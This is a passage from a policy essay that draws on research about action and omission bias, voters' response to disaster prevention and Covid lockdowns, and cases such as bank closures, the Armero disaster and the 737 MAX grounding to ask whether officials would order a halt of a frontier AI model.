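The best-known evidence for action bias comes from soccer. A penalty kick reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper must choose whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the center before seeing clearly where the ball is going. *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 286 penalties from top leagues and championships. The keepers dived 94 percent of the time (Thompson, 2008, *Goalkeeper Science*), although kickers aimed about 29 percent of their shots at the center. Keepers who stayed in the center saved a third of the penalties, compared with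 about 14 percent for those who dived left and 13 percent for those who dived right.

Bar-Eli and colleagues attribute this to what people expect of goalkeepers. Diving is normal, so a keeper who dives the wrong way has at least tried, while one who stands still and concedes a goal looks foolish. A survey of 32 leading Israeli keepers gives this explanation modest support. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, 15 said their position would affect how bad they felt about conceding, and 11 of those said they would feel worse if they had stayed in the center. The other 17 keepers said it would make no difference.

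Keepers may have good reasons to dive. In this sample they stayed in the center for only 18 kicks and saved six of them, so the true success rate of staying could be as low as about 16 percent, hardly better than diving. If keepers stayed more often, kickers would also aim for the corners more often, and the advantage would disappear. *Should I stay or should I go?* reanalyzes the same kicks along with 1,043 penalties from the German Bundesliga and rejects the conclusion that keepers dive too much. It's therefore doubtful that the keepers were making a mistake, although their survey answers still suggest that some of them found inaction harder to live with.

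Patt and Zeckhauser (2000), in *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, found a different sort of action bias by asking people which of two hypothetical environmental sites they would help. Participants tended to improve one site rather than keep the other from getting worse, although the choice of which site to describe as improving was arbitrary. Patt and Zeckhauser think people like to bring about gains themselves, even when they have no boss or voter to impress.

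Such a preference wouldn't lead to more halts, because a halt can only stop things from getting worse. An official who wants to show an improvement might prefer to open a testing center or pay for safety research.

### What people expect

People may react more strongly to harm that follows unexpected behavior, which would reconcile the two biases. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller called this idea norm theory in 1986. When something unusual leads to a bad result, we can easily imagine the usual thing happening instead, so the result seems avoidable. Doing nothing is usually normal, which produces omission bias, but goalkeepers normally dive, so for them the bias reverses.

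Baron and Ritov's *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* discusses a version of this explanation from Robert Prentice and Jonathan Koehler, who found a bias toward whatever is normal and suggested that experimenters had sometimes mistaken it for omission bias.

If norm theory is right, experimenters should be able to reverse the bias by changing what people expect. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, did this by asking Dutch students about two imaginary soccer coaches. One coach brings in three new players for a match and the other keeps the same team. Both lose 3–0. Some students read that both teams had also lost their previous match, some that both had won it, and some nothing about it. They then said which coach would regret the decision more. In one of the experiments they also rated each coach's responsibility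 for the defeat, from 1 to 7.

| Previous match | Coach who made changes regrets more | Coach who changed nothing regrets more | Responsibility of coach who made changes | Responsibility of coach who changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 91% | 9% | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| No information | 78% | 22% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Lost | 31% | 69% | 3.2 | 5.2 |

The regret figures combine three experiments with 390 students, 75 of whom rated responsibility. After an earlier defeat, students expected the coach to act, and they held the coach who didn't act more responsible than the one who did.

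Jamison and colleagues found that people put less blame on the characters who did nothing, but expected them to feel slightly more regret. Because blame and regret can differ in this way, the responsibility ratings are the better guide to how the public might treat an official.

An earlier defeat had this effect only if the coach could learn something about the team from it. In another experiment, with 100 students, half read that the two amateur teams had lost their earlier match to another amateur side, and 42 of these 50 held the passive coach more responsible for the next defeat. The other half read that the teams had lost to top professionals, as any amateur side would expect. Those students split almost evenly, with 28 choosing the passive coach and 22 the active one.

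People's judgments also depend on whether the action changes something already under way. Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub (2023), in *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action*, gave Iranian participants stories about investments, jobs, courses and parties during the Covid pandemic. When a character switched course and it went badly, participants expected the character to feel 0.58 standard deviations more regret than if the character had stayed put. When a character started something new, the difference in expected regret between acting and not acting was small enough to be due to chance.

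A stop order changes something under way, so it looks more like a reversal than holding back a model that nobody is using yet, especially if the official giving the order had earlier cleared the model. This difference fits the FDA's record of being slower to withdraw drugs than to refuse them. The stories are only a loose comparison, though, because their characters were changing their own earlier choices, while an official usually interrupts other people's.

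### Before and after an incident

Before any serious incident, people expect developers to release models and customers to keep using them, so they will blame an official who orders a halt for the losses it causes. After an incident that many people have seen or suffered from, they expect the government to respond. If the official does nothing and a second incident follows, people will blame the official for failing to act, like the coach who lost twice with the same team. Officials will therefore probably hold back before a visible incident and feel pressure to act after one.

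The coach ratings give a rough idea of how far the threshold might move. If we use them as a and b and assume no credit for averted harm, a/b is about 1.6 after a win and 0.6 after a loss. Where society's threshold is 1 percent, the official's would fall from 1.6 percent to 0.6 percent. This calculation is only illustrative because the ratings are points on a scale. A real disaster would probably change people's expectations far more than a soccer match.

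Only some incidents would probably lead people to expect a halt. If criminals used one company's model to shut down a hospital, people might expect officials to halt other models with the same abilities. If the cause was a careless employee, or an old model that hardly anyone still used, officials could leave other models alone without seeming negligent.

Officials could also feel this pressure without an earlier incident if something drew people's attention to the option of a halt. Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026), in *What you see is what you regret*, found that drawing attention to some of a person's options increased regret over both actions and omissions. They suggest that the difference in regret between the two may depend less on whether people acted than on which alternatives they have in mind. A leaked memo in which staff recommended a halt might have this effect, because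 if harm followed, people could easily imagine the official having taken the advice.

The prediction is better supported for action in general than for halts. The coach who brought in three new players got less blame, although the team lost by the same score. After an incident, an official might satisfy the public by announcing an inquiry or new tests, which would cost less than a halt and upset fewer people.

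### Experiments closer to government

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers, and they had nothing at stake. They also knew what harm had followed and judged one person acting alone. Officials decide with lawyers, advisers and superiors, and usually don't know what would have happened otherwise.

*Do we regret group actions more than group inactions?* (2025) based three experiments on the 2024 stalemate in the US Congress over aid to Ukraine. Participants read that the stalemate had done harm and that Congress had caused it either actively or passively. Results were mixed across the experiments, but combined they showed a small tendency to regret action more, so the usual bias may be weaker when people judge a legislature.

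Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger studied a decision closer to a halt in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims* (1994), in which participants judged whether a risky drug should be on the American market. Participants tolerated more risk from a drug already on sale than from one awaiting approval, and the gap widened when they expected to have to justify their decision. The participants weren't regulators, but regulators routinely have to justify their decisions, so the gap may be at least as wide for them.

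Elected politicians seem to be attached to existing policy too. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues gave the same decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to ordinary citizens. The politicians were more likely than the citizens to keep a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo, and more likely to continue backing a project that had already cost money. Before an incident, politicians may therefore be even slower to approve a halt than the experiments with students suggest. Once a halt has been in place for some time, it becomes the status quo, and the same attachment could make them slow to lift it.

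## Whether voters reward prevention

If voters gave officials more credit for averted harm, lopsided blame would matter much less. In the original example, giving the official credit for half of the averted harm instead of 2 percent would cut the official's threshold from 6.7 percent to about 1.3 percent, close to society's 1 percent. Political scientists have looked for this kind of credit in election results, surveys and the first months of the Covid pandemic.

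### Relief and preparedness in American counties

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, asked whether voters reward presidents for preparing for natural disasters, for sending relief afterwards, or both. They combined records of disaster damage, federal spending and presidential votes in more than 3,000 US counties across the five elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief included payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and firefighter training. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

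Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself across elections, because presidents may send more money to counties that already support them, which would skew a comparison between counties. After accounting for national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous vote, they tested whether the president's party did better than usual in a county that had received more money than usual in the three years before an election.

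Increasing relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable benefit for the party. Its estimated effect was slightly below zero, and the top of the 95 percent range was only about a seventh of the effect of relief.

They also tested possible reasons. Voters were no more grateful for preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably isn't the explanation. Large projects did no better than small ones. Even relief won votes only when the government paid it directly to individuals, and spending on things like clearing debris had no visible effect. This is discouraging for an official considering a halt, because a halt doesn't pay individuals anything.

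### How they got to $15

Healy and Malhotra's best-known figure is that $1 of preparedness saves about $15 in later damage. They found that a county that received 1 percent more preparedness money over two presidential terms suffered about 0.105 percent less damage in the next term. Damage across the country averaged $47 billion a term, so a 0.105 percent reduction is about $49.4 million. One percent of the preparedness spending over two terms was $6.7 million, so each dollar avoided $7.37 of damage in the next term alone.

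A levee lasts longer than one term, so the estimate includes the benefits in later terms. It assumes an interest rate of 4 percent a year and that preparedness loses 6 percent of its effectiveness a year. The benefit in each term is therefore about a third less than in the term before, and the total is about $15.

The figure is fairly uncertain, because the margin of error on the 0.105 percent alone would allow anything from about $3 to $27. It's also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and the next project would probably save less. Even at $3, preparedness would be a good investment, but presidents had no electoral reason to make it.

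Voters sometimes notice prevention. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 percent of California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. That year, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as the top concern. An official who wanted credit for preventing a second disaster would have had to act quickly.

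Voters may also be more likely to reward prevention when it is publicized. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, under a Democratic president, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9 percent more favorable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

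### How rational voters could punish prevention

Healy and Malhotra conclude that voters are shortsighted. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) shows that fully rational voters could behave the same way. In its mathematical model, politicians know their own motives but voters don't. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can stop prevention.

Suppose 80 percent of politicians are prudent and spend on prevention only when it's worthwhile, which it is in three terms out of ten. The other 20 percent are self-serving and want to spend every term, perhaps because their friends get the contracts. Voters see the spending but can't tell before the next election whether it was worthwhile.

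If politicians did what they wanted, the prudent 80 percent would spend in three-tenths of their terms, and the self-serving 20 percent would spend in all of them. Prudent politicians would then spend in 24 percent of all terms and self-serving ones in 20 percent, so a voter who sees spending should put the chance that the incumbent is self-serving at 20 out of 44, or about 45 percent. The chance is only 20 percent for an unknown challenger, so the voter sensibly picks the challenger. An incumbent who didn't spend must be prudent, so the voter keeps them.

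Politicians can anticipate this. A prudent politician who wants another term will not fund a worthwhile project, and a self-serving one will also hold back if he values office more than the contracts. When nobody spends, voters can't tell who is prudent. They know that politicians are neglecting good projects, but they have no reason to replace the incumbent because a new politician would face the same incentives. If an incumbent did spend, voters would suspect him of being self-serving, since a self-serving politician gains whether or not the project is any good.

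This leads to the three results Gailmard and Patty report: voters are certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, re-elect them at very high rates anyway, and would punish a politician who spent more. Teaching voters about the benefits of prevention might therefore not be enough, because these voters already know about the benefits but doubt the politician.

Voters could have similar doubts about a halt. An official who stops a frontier model says it's dangerous, but might also be helping a competitor or punishing a company the government dislikes. When Commerce took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, the company had already quarreled with the administration over military uses, so a voter could reasonably suspect a grudge even if the danger was real.

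The comparison is weaker in one respect, because only spending looks suspicious in the model. An official who refuses to halt an AI system can look just as self-serving if the developer's executives have donated millions to the president. Voters who distrust both choices might wait for independent testers to tell them which official to believe.

### What voters want when researchers ask them

Surveys mostly find that people like prevention. Unlike election results, they can show whether voters dislike prevention or just never hear about it.

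In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide a $100 million budget between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median person gave 48 percent to preparedness, whereas the federal government had been spending about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness.

They also tested whether information changes people's minds. Everyone read that natural disasters had caused more than $1 trillion in damage since the 1980s. One randomly chosen group also read that, according to experts, better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Another group read about the kinds of relief the government can offer. People who got no extra information gave preparedness an average of $44.4 million. Reading about Katrina raised that average by $5.25 million, while reading about relief made no clear difference.

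The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats. It was also small, considering that people had just read that preparation could prevent 93 percent of the damage from a famous disaster. An official who defends a halt will rarely have a number like that. Independent experts could estimate the damage a halted model might have done, but they are likely to disagree.

In a second experiment, people considered a dam that would prevent about $20 million of flood damage. Some read that it would cost $14 million, others $8 million or $2 million. Average support, on a scale up to 100, was 63 at the highest price and about 68 at the lowest, so a sevenfold difference in cost had little effect on opinion. This could help an official who orders an expensive halt, although nobody in the survey had to pay for the dam.

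Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through disasters were no more supportive of preparedness than anyone else, whether exposure was measured by self-reports or by local records of damage and injuries. This casts some doubt on the prediction that officials will face more pressure to halt after an incident. Harm alone may not make people want prevention. They may also need to believe that prevention would have worked, as Californians apparently did after watching the levees fail in New Orleans.

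Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed the public and state legislators. The public was as interested in disaster preparedness as in relief. Legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but said they paid less attention to attentive voters' preferences on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief. Officials might likewise underestimate how much support a halt would get.

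### Voters who know about the prevention

In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) make the most thorough challenge to Healy and Malhotra. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent preferred the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

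People also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Some governors had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for prevention or relief, while others had refused. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. It raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

The respondents knew almost nothing about these governors except what they had spent, so the experiment exaggerates how much prevention would matter in a real campaign. But it suggests that the voters Healy and Malhotra studied were unaware of prevention spending rather than opposed to it. A flood defense gets little news coverage, while everyone in a flooded town hears about the relief.

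The same survey gives some evidence against Gailmard and Patty's explanation. When people rated reasons for preferring relief, the risk of corruption and waste in prevention spending was not among the most persuasive. But they were judging prevention in general, and might be more suspicious of a particular politician's project.

Gilens and colleagues looked for state ballot measures devoted to disaster prevention to see whether people vote as they answer surveys. Voters approved 9 of the 11 (82 percent) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with 75 percent of all measures that reached those ballots through legislatures. The difference amounts to less than one extra measure passing, but the approvals still show that voters will pay for prevention when they decide on it directly.

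A halt would get the publicity that flood defenses lack, but most of the early coverage would be about what people had lost. Nicholas Short, one of the researchers, said in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that a backlash against prevention spending is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support the project, and officials explain that it's needed to avoid terrible losses. A sudden halt on one company's model, based on classified tests, could easily fail all three conditions.

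### Covid restrictions before elections

Covid lockdowns resemble an AI halt more closely than flood defenses do. They closed businesses and kept people at home, and nobody could identify the people they saved. The main difference is that the danger from Covid was visible. By the time most European governments acted, people had seen hospitals in northern Italy fill with patients. An official halting an AI model may have only test results as evidence.

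Some leaders behaved as if they expected voters to punish restrictions. *Electoral Concerns Reduce Restrictive Measures During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2021) compared countries closer to an election with countries further from one. It also distinguished leaders who could run again from those barred by their constitutions. If leaders were worried about re-election, an approaching vote should matter most to those who could still run.

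Leaders who could seek another term imposed weaker restrictions when the election was nearer. The difference came mainly from the measures most likely to hurt the economy, which suggests leaders particularly feared blame for economic losses. This is some of the best evidence that politicians hold back on costly precautions for electoral reasons.

Other researchers found a less consistent pattern. Murray, Parker and Wong (2020), in *Election Politics and Health Policy during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, estimated that national policies were 34 percent looser when a president or prime minister faced an election within three months of the initial outbreak, and 23 percent looser when the election was within six months. Among US governors, however, policies varied with party but not with the timing of elections. *Elections and Policies* (2023) found that countries holding elections during the first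 year of the pandemic relaxed restrictions as the vote approached. Poorer, less democratic and less trusting countries accounted for this pattern, so it may not apply to the United States or most of the EU.

The country of Georgia shows the harm such a delay can do. Its government hesitated to bring back unpopular restrictions before the parliamentary election of October 31, 2020. Three weeks before the vote, the prime minister said, "The political process comes first, which we won't and can't stop." *The Approach to the COVID-19 Pandemic in Georgia* cites an independent estimate that the election led to at least 100,000 extra cases and 1,250 extra deaths. Rallies and campaigning would have caused some of these cases and deaths even under stricter rules.

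### Whether lockdowns cost leaders support

The leaders who held back may have misjudged their voters, at least at first. Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, happened to have a survey running in 15 Western European countries in March 2020, when seven of them (Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom) began national lockdowns. The survey firm sent invitations in batches, so some people in each country answered just before the lockdown and others just after. The two groups were similar in age, education and political interest, so it is reasonable to attribute a difference between them to what changed in between.

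| Measure | Change after lockdown |
|---|---|
| Intention to vote for the leader's party | Up 4.1 to 4.3 points |
| Trust in government | Up 2.4 to 3.2 percent of the scale |
| Satisfaction with democracy | Up 2.8 to 3.2 percent of the scale |

When Bol and colleagues counted all the parties in government, the gain in voting intentions rose to 6 points. School and workplace closures had no such effect, although they too were costly. The leader's announcement of a lockdown didn't have a statistically significant effect either. Bol and colleagues think people saw that strict measures were necessary and rewarded the leaders who took them.

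People may instead have rallied behind their leaders because they were frightened, as they often do after a terrorist attack. President Trump's approval reached 49 percent in Gallup's polling that spring, matching the best of his first term, although critics accused him of responding slowly. Bol and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by adjusting for the number of deaths and the passage of time. But in a 2021 study of the Netherlands, the political scientist Dominik Schraff found that the lockdown's apparent effect on trust disappeared when he adjusted for time more flexibly, and that rising infections explained the change better.

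If voters rewarded the precaution itself, an official who halts a dangerous AI model could hope for a similar reward. But if they were reacting to a visible threat, the official would get the reward only after an incident had frightened people, and might get it without ordering a halt.

Voters may also not have cared much about how well governments handled the pandemic. In survey experiments in India, the United Kingdom and the United States, they seemed unlikely to reward or punish politicians for how they handled it (Acharya, Gerring and Reeves, 2021, *Being close to an election does not make health more politically relevant*). A second American survey, three weeks before the 2020 election, gave similar results. People were more likely to blame the government for letting the virus spread, but their support for the incumbent didn't change. Politicians who are blamed in surveys may therefore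 lose fewer votes than expected.

### How long the gratitude lasted

Bol's survey ended in early April 2020, so it covers only the first days or weeks of each lockdown. *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* (Satherley, Zubielevitch and colleagues, 2022) covers a longer period, using a survey of about 42,000 New Zealanders who answered on different days between late 2019 and late 2020. New Zealand's Labour-led government announced a very strict lockdown on March 23, 2020.

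Satisfaction with the government jumped immediately, and five months later it was still higher than before the lockdown. But the gains faded among supporters of National, the main opposition party. Their support for Labour returned to its earlier level after about 29 days, and their satisfaction with the government after about 60. They also became more dissatisfied with the economy than Labour voters did.

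New Zealand's Covid lockdown is close to the best case for a government hoping that voters will reward prevention. The country had almost no new infections for several weeks afterward, so people could see that the lockdown had worked. Labour, the governing party, won half the vote in October 2020. It won only 27 percent three years later, when voters were worried about inflation and many had tired of restrictions.

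Elsewhere, the gratitude usually faded sooner. Satherley and colleagues cite research showing that approval of Sweden's government rose early in the pandemic, then fell between April and September 2020. Only two weeks into Germany's first lockdown, people there began to lose confidence that the benefits of restrictions outweighed the economic costs.

This pattern suggests that an official could get some public credit in the first weeks of a halt, especially from people who already support the government. That credit might outlast a short halt, but during a long one the other party's voters would probably be the first to withdraw their support, while customers and investors continued to take losses.

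### What Americans think about slowing AI

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at the University of Chicago, most American adults said AI was developing too fast. That result doesn't show how many of them would accept a government order that took away a model they use, or whom they would trust to issue one.

Earlier polls show that support for a pause depends on how the question is worded. In April 2023, soon after technologists published an open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI systems, the polling company YouGov asked Americans whether they supported "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Between 58 and 61 percent did, depending on how YouGov introduced the question, and 19 to 23 percent were opposed. The research group Rethink Priorities then asked about a pause in more neutral terms and found a bare majority, 51 percent,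 in favor and 25 percent against.

Support looks stronger when a question mentions safety. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 percent wanted faster development with fewer rules. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter, reported in October 2025 that 64 percent of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed.

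None of these questions describes the kind of halt an official would order. "Some kinds of AI development" could mean almost anything, and few people would lose anything they already have if nobody built superhuman AI. The questions come closest to describing a halt on training. Withdrawing a model already in use would be a harder test of public support, because some respondents would be its customers.

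### Approval and votes

A person can approve of a halt without changing their vote because of it. Gallup regularly asks people to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country, and in 2025 hardly anyone named AI. The issue has probably become more important to voters since then, given the incidents of 2026 and a November campaign in which AI money was an issue. But voters still weigh a candidate's position on AI against prices, jobs and party loyalty.

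A halt could lose a president votes even if most voters approve of it, because people who lose a tool they rely on are more likely to remember the halt at the next election than people who mildly approved of it. As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 voters, 60 approve of a halt and 20 oppose it. If one of the 60 switches to the president's party because of the halt, and three of the 20 switch away because it hurt their business, the president loses a net two votes.

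There is still a good case that public support would protect an official who orders a halt. Supporters of slowing AI outnumber opponents in all of these polls, and Gilens and colleagues found that voters of both parties like prevention when they know about it. If officials underrate this support, as Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor think legislators do, some are refusing halts out of a partly mistaken fear. European leaders who imposed lockdowns in March 2020 gained support within days, even though a lockdown disrupts ordinary people's lives far more than losing one AI model would.

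The protection would be much less reliable if the danger were invisible, if the halt lasted for months, or if voters suspected the official's motives. It would also protect an unelected official only indirectly, if the president noticed the public's approval and cared more about it than about a call from an executive.

Public opinion may influence officials more through the blame they would face for failing to order a halt. If most people think AI is moving too fast, an official who refused to stop a model that then caused a disaster could hardly claim that nobody wanted a halt. That would raise b and so lower the official's threshold, even if voters gave no extra credit for averted harm.

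## What officials with stop powers have done in other fields

If officials fear voters, they should be least willing to order a costly stop just before an election. Failing banks are a good test of this because depositors, borrowers and shareholders notice at once when a government closes a bank or takes it over. If the government waits, the bank often loses more money, and taxpayers may have to cover the extra losses years later.

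### Failing banks before elections

Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 major emerging markets in the 1990s. About 25 percent of the banks failed during the seven-year study. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its license before an election than after one.

This pattern remained after Brown and Dinç allowed for several innocent explanations. Governments often spend heavily in election years, which might keep weak banks from failing. A government that can choose the election date might pick a calm moment. A new ruling party might close banks that belonged to its predecessor's friends, and the International Monetary Fund might demand closures in return for a loan. Brown and Dinç also allowed for each bank's own finances and for lasting differences between countries. They concluded that politics also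 explains much of why bank failures within a country come in clusters.

Some of these countries had weaker institutions than the United States, but Liu and Ngo (2014) found a similar pattern among American banks, which were about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election. These elections have fixed dates, so governors couldn't have timed them for when banks were healthy.

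The drop was twice as large where the governor also controlled both houses of the state legislature, and this control accounted for the entire average effect. That is odd if governors were acting out of fear, since a governor with that much control has less to fear. Perhaps many governors would like to postpone a bank failure but only the powerful ones can. If so, the finding supports the view that pressure from above matters as well as blame from voters.

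Governments took over more banks after the vote, so they had probably delayed most of these closures rather than abandoned them. A delay of a few months increases a bank's losses. But a developer may replace a frontier AI model within months, so delaying a halt that long could amount to never ordering it.

### The evacuation of Armero

Nevado del Ruiz is an ice-capped volcano in Colombia. On the night of November 13, 1985, a fairly small eruption melted part of the ice and sent mud down the river valleys. The mud killed about 23,000 people, more than 20,000 of them in Armero, a town of 29,000.

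Scientists had expected something like this. Climbers and local people felt tremors from November 1984, and in March 1985 a United Nations seismologist, John Tomblin, recommended monitoring equipment, a hazard map and an evacuation plan. According to the National Research Council's *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, Colombia's geological institute, INGEOMINAS, noted that earthquakes like these had accompanied large eruptions about 25 percent of the time. A steam explosion on September 11 finally got the government's attention. The institute's first hazard map, finished on October 7, showed mud covering all of Armero. The institute put the chance of catastrophic mudflows at 100 percent if the volcano erupted.

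Government officials complained that the map was too alarming. Members of Congress criticized the geologists and the civil defense agency for warnings that they said might scare the public. The National Research Council's team later found no sign that the warnings had done so.

The geologist Barry Voight reconstructed the decisions that followed. In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) wrote that the government "was not willing to bear the economic or political costs" of an early evacuation or a false alarm, and he called the disaster a calculated risk. His longer account, published in Spanish in La Red's *Desastres y Sociedad* (1996), describes a conscious decision by local and national governments to leave people where they were until the danger was certain. An evacuation might have lasted indefinitely, the government was short of money, and officials also had to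 consider looters, guerrillas and residents who refused to go. There had also been a recent false alarm in 1976, when 74,000 people on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe left their homes for a big eruption that never came, and the abuse fell on the volcanologists.

Waiting was not obviously foolish in October. If the 25 percent chance of an eruption was spread evenly over a year, the chance in any one week was about half a percent, and keeping Armero empty for a week would have saved about 100 lives on average. That sounds worth doing, but the same calculation would have applied each following week. The government might have had to house 29,000 people for a year, with a 75 percent chance of no eruption.

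By the afternoon of November 13 the choice was much easier, because the volcano had started erupting and an evacuation would have meant only one wet night on a hill.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:06 p.m. | A steam explosion. Ash reaches Armero about two hours later. |
| 5:00 p.m. | The regional emergency committee meets in Ibagué and has the police alert stations near the rivers. |
| 7:30 p.m. | By one account the Red Cross orders Armero to evacuate. By another, it reports that conditions are back to normal. |
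| 9:08 p.m. | The main eruption begins. |
| 9:45 p.m. | The regional civil defense director tries to radio an evacuation order to Armero but can't get through. |
| About 10:30 p.m. | Nearby towns radio Armero that the mud is coming. |
| About 11:00 p.m. | The mud arrives. |

Nobody was clearly responsible for giving the order. The mayor, the committee in Ibagué and the national government could all have pushed for it, but Voight thinks local leaders in centralized countries tend to wait for permission. He blames a lack of will to act more than broken radios, because enough messages got through.

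The National Research Council's *The Warning Period* (1991) puts more weight on misunderstanding. Officials in the area told its team that some people expected only ash or an ordinary flood, and that the mayor expected slow mud that would leave plenty of time. The mayor had not been afraid to ask for an evacuation in September, when a landslide blocked the river above the town. The team also doubted that people would have left in the dark and rain for a vague reason. Fear of a false alarm therefore seems a good explanation for the inaction in the weeks before the eruption, but a weaker one for the last few hours.

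The mayor was on his ham radio, reportedly saying that he didn't think there was much danger, when the mud swept him away. The constitution barred President Belisario Betancur from seeking a second consecutive term, and he left office on schedule the following August.

After Armero, Colombian officials became quicker to order evacuations, but still not quick enough. When strong tremors began late on January 3, 1986, they evacuated about 15,000 people but took more than six hours to start. A mudflow would have arrived by then, though none came. In 1989 another volcano, Galeras, became active above the city of Pasto. The mayor promoted evacuations and a national agency declared an alert without consulting local officials, but no disaster followed, and business groups and residents were angry. The next governor and mayor played down the danger and resisted further precautions, according to Omar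 Darío Cardona's article in La Red, so the false alarm undid much of what officials had learned from Armero.

### Three days with the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground any type of aircraft in the United States with a single order. Daniel Elwell was its acting head in March 2019.

A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed on October 29, 2018. About a month later, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the same fault would cause about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

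China and Indonesia grounded the 737 MAX on March 11, and Europe and India followed on March 12. The Points Guy's *Why the FAA was the last to ground the 737 MAX* describes a foreign regulator that banned the plane as a precaution while admitting it had too little flight data to judge. The FAA drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of data and issued a notice supporting continued flights. Canada grounded the MAX on March 13, and a few hours later President Trump announced that the United States would too. The FAA cited evidence from the crash site and newly refined satellite tracking, which made the two accidents look alike.

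Some FAA engineers recommended grounding the Boeing Max sooner because they saw similarities between the two crashes, but officials at headquarters and in Seattle decided against it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found this four years later in a review of the engineers' emails, Shepardson reported for Reuters. One engineer had drafted an estimate that the risk of deaths was 13 times higher than the FAA's standard allowed, according to KTVZ. The draft also put the chance of another accident within 60 days at 25 percent, though AP's *FAA overruled engineers, let Boeing Max keep flying* (2023) calls the analysis unfinished.

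News outlets interpreted the inspector general's findings differently. According to AP's headline, the FAA overruled its engineers, whereas AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* concludes that the agency was waiting for better data. HSToday notes that the FAA broadly followed its own process, though the inspector general wanted that process improved.

The FAA's three-day wait for data that might have made the grounding unnecessary could pass a rough cost-benefit test. If the engineer was right about the 60 days, the chance of a crash in any three days was about 1.4 percent. Multiplied by the average toll of the first two crashes, that is about 2.5 expected deaths, which the Transportation Department would have valued at around $25 million. Shepardson reported that the whole 20-month grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, or about $100 million for every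 three days. But this estimate counts only the usual value of the lives lost, and a third crash would have cost far more than that. Passengers also hadn't agreed to take the risk while the FAA collected its data.

Boeing pressed its case, and its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned Trump on March 12 to vouch for the plane. The company was the country's largest exporter and, by AirInsight's count, had orders for 5,011 MAX aircraft. But senators were calling for a grounding, and passengers were refusing to fly on the plane. By the third day an official had more to fear from being the last regulator in the world to act than from Boeing. Foreign regulators had in effect changed what people expected, which fits the experiments in which coaches got more blame for doing nothing after a defeat.

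The FAA had also approved the MAX, so grounding it meant admitting it might have made a mistake. In May 2019 the agency still defended its certification process to Congress, saying it had served the country well for over 60 years (FAA, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2019).

Critics quickly faulted the FAA, mostly for acting too late. Six days after the grounding, the transportation secretary asked for an audit of how the agency had certified the plane, according to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022). Senator Ted Cruz planned to investigate why the agency had waited until nearly every other affected country had acted (Axios, *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, 2019). Elwell kept his career, running the agency until a permanent head arrived that August and then returning to his job as deputy.

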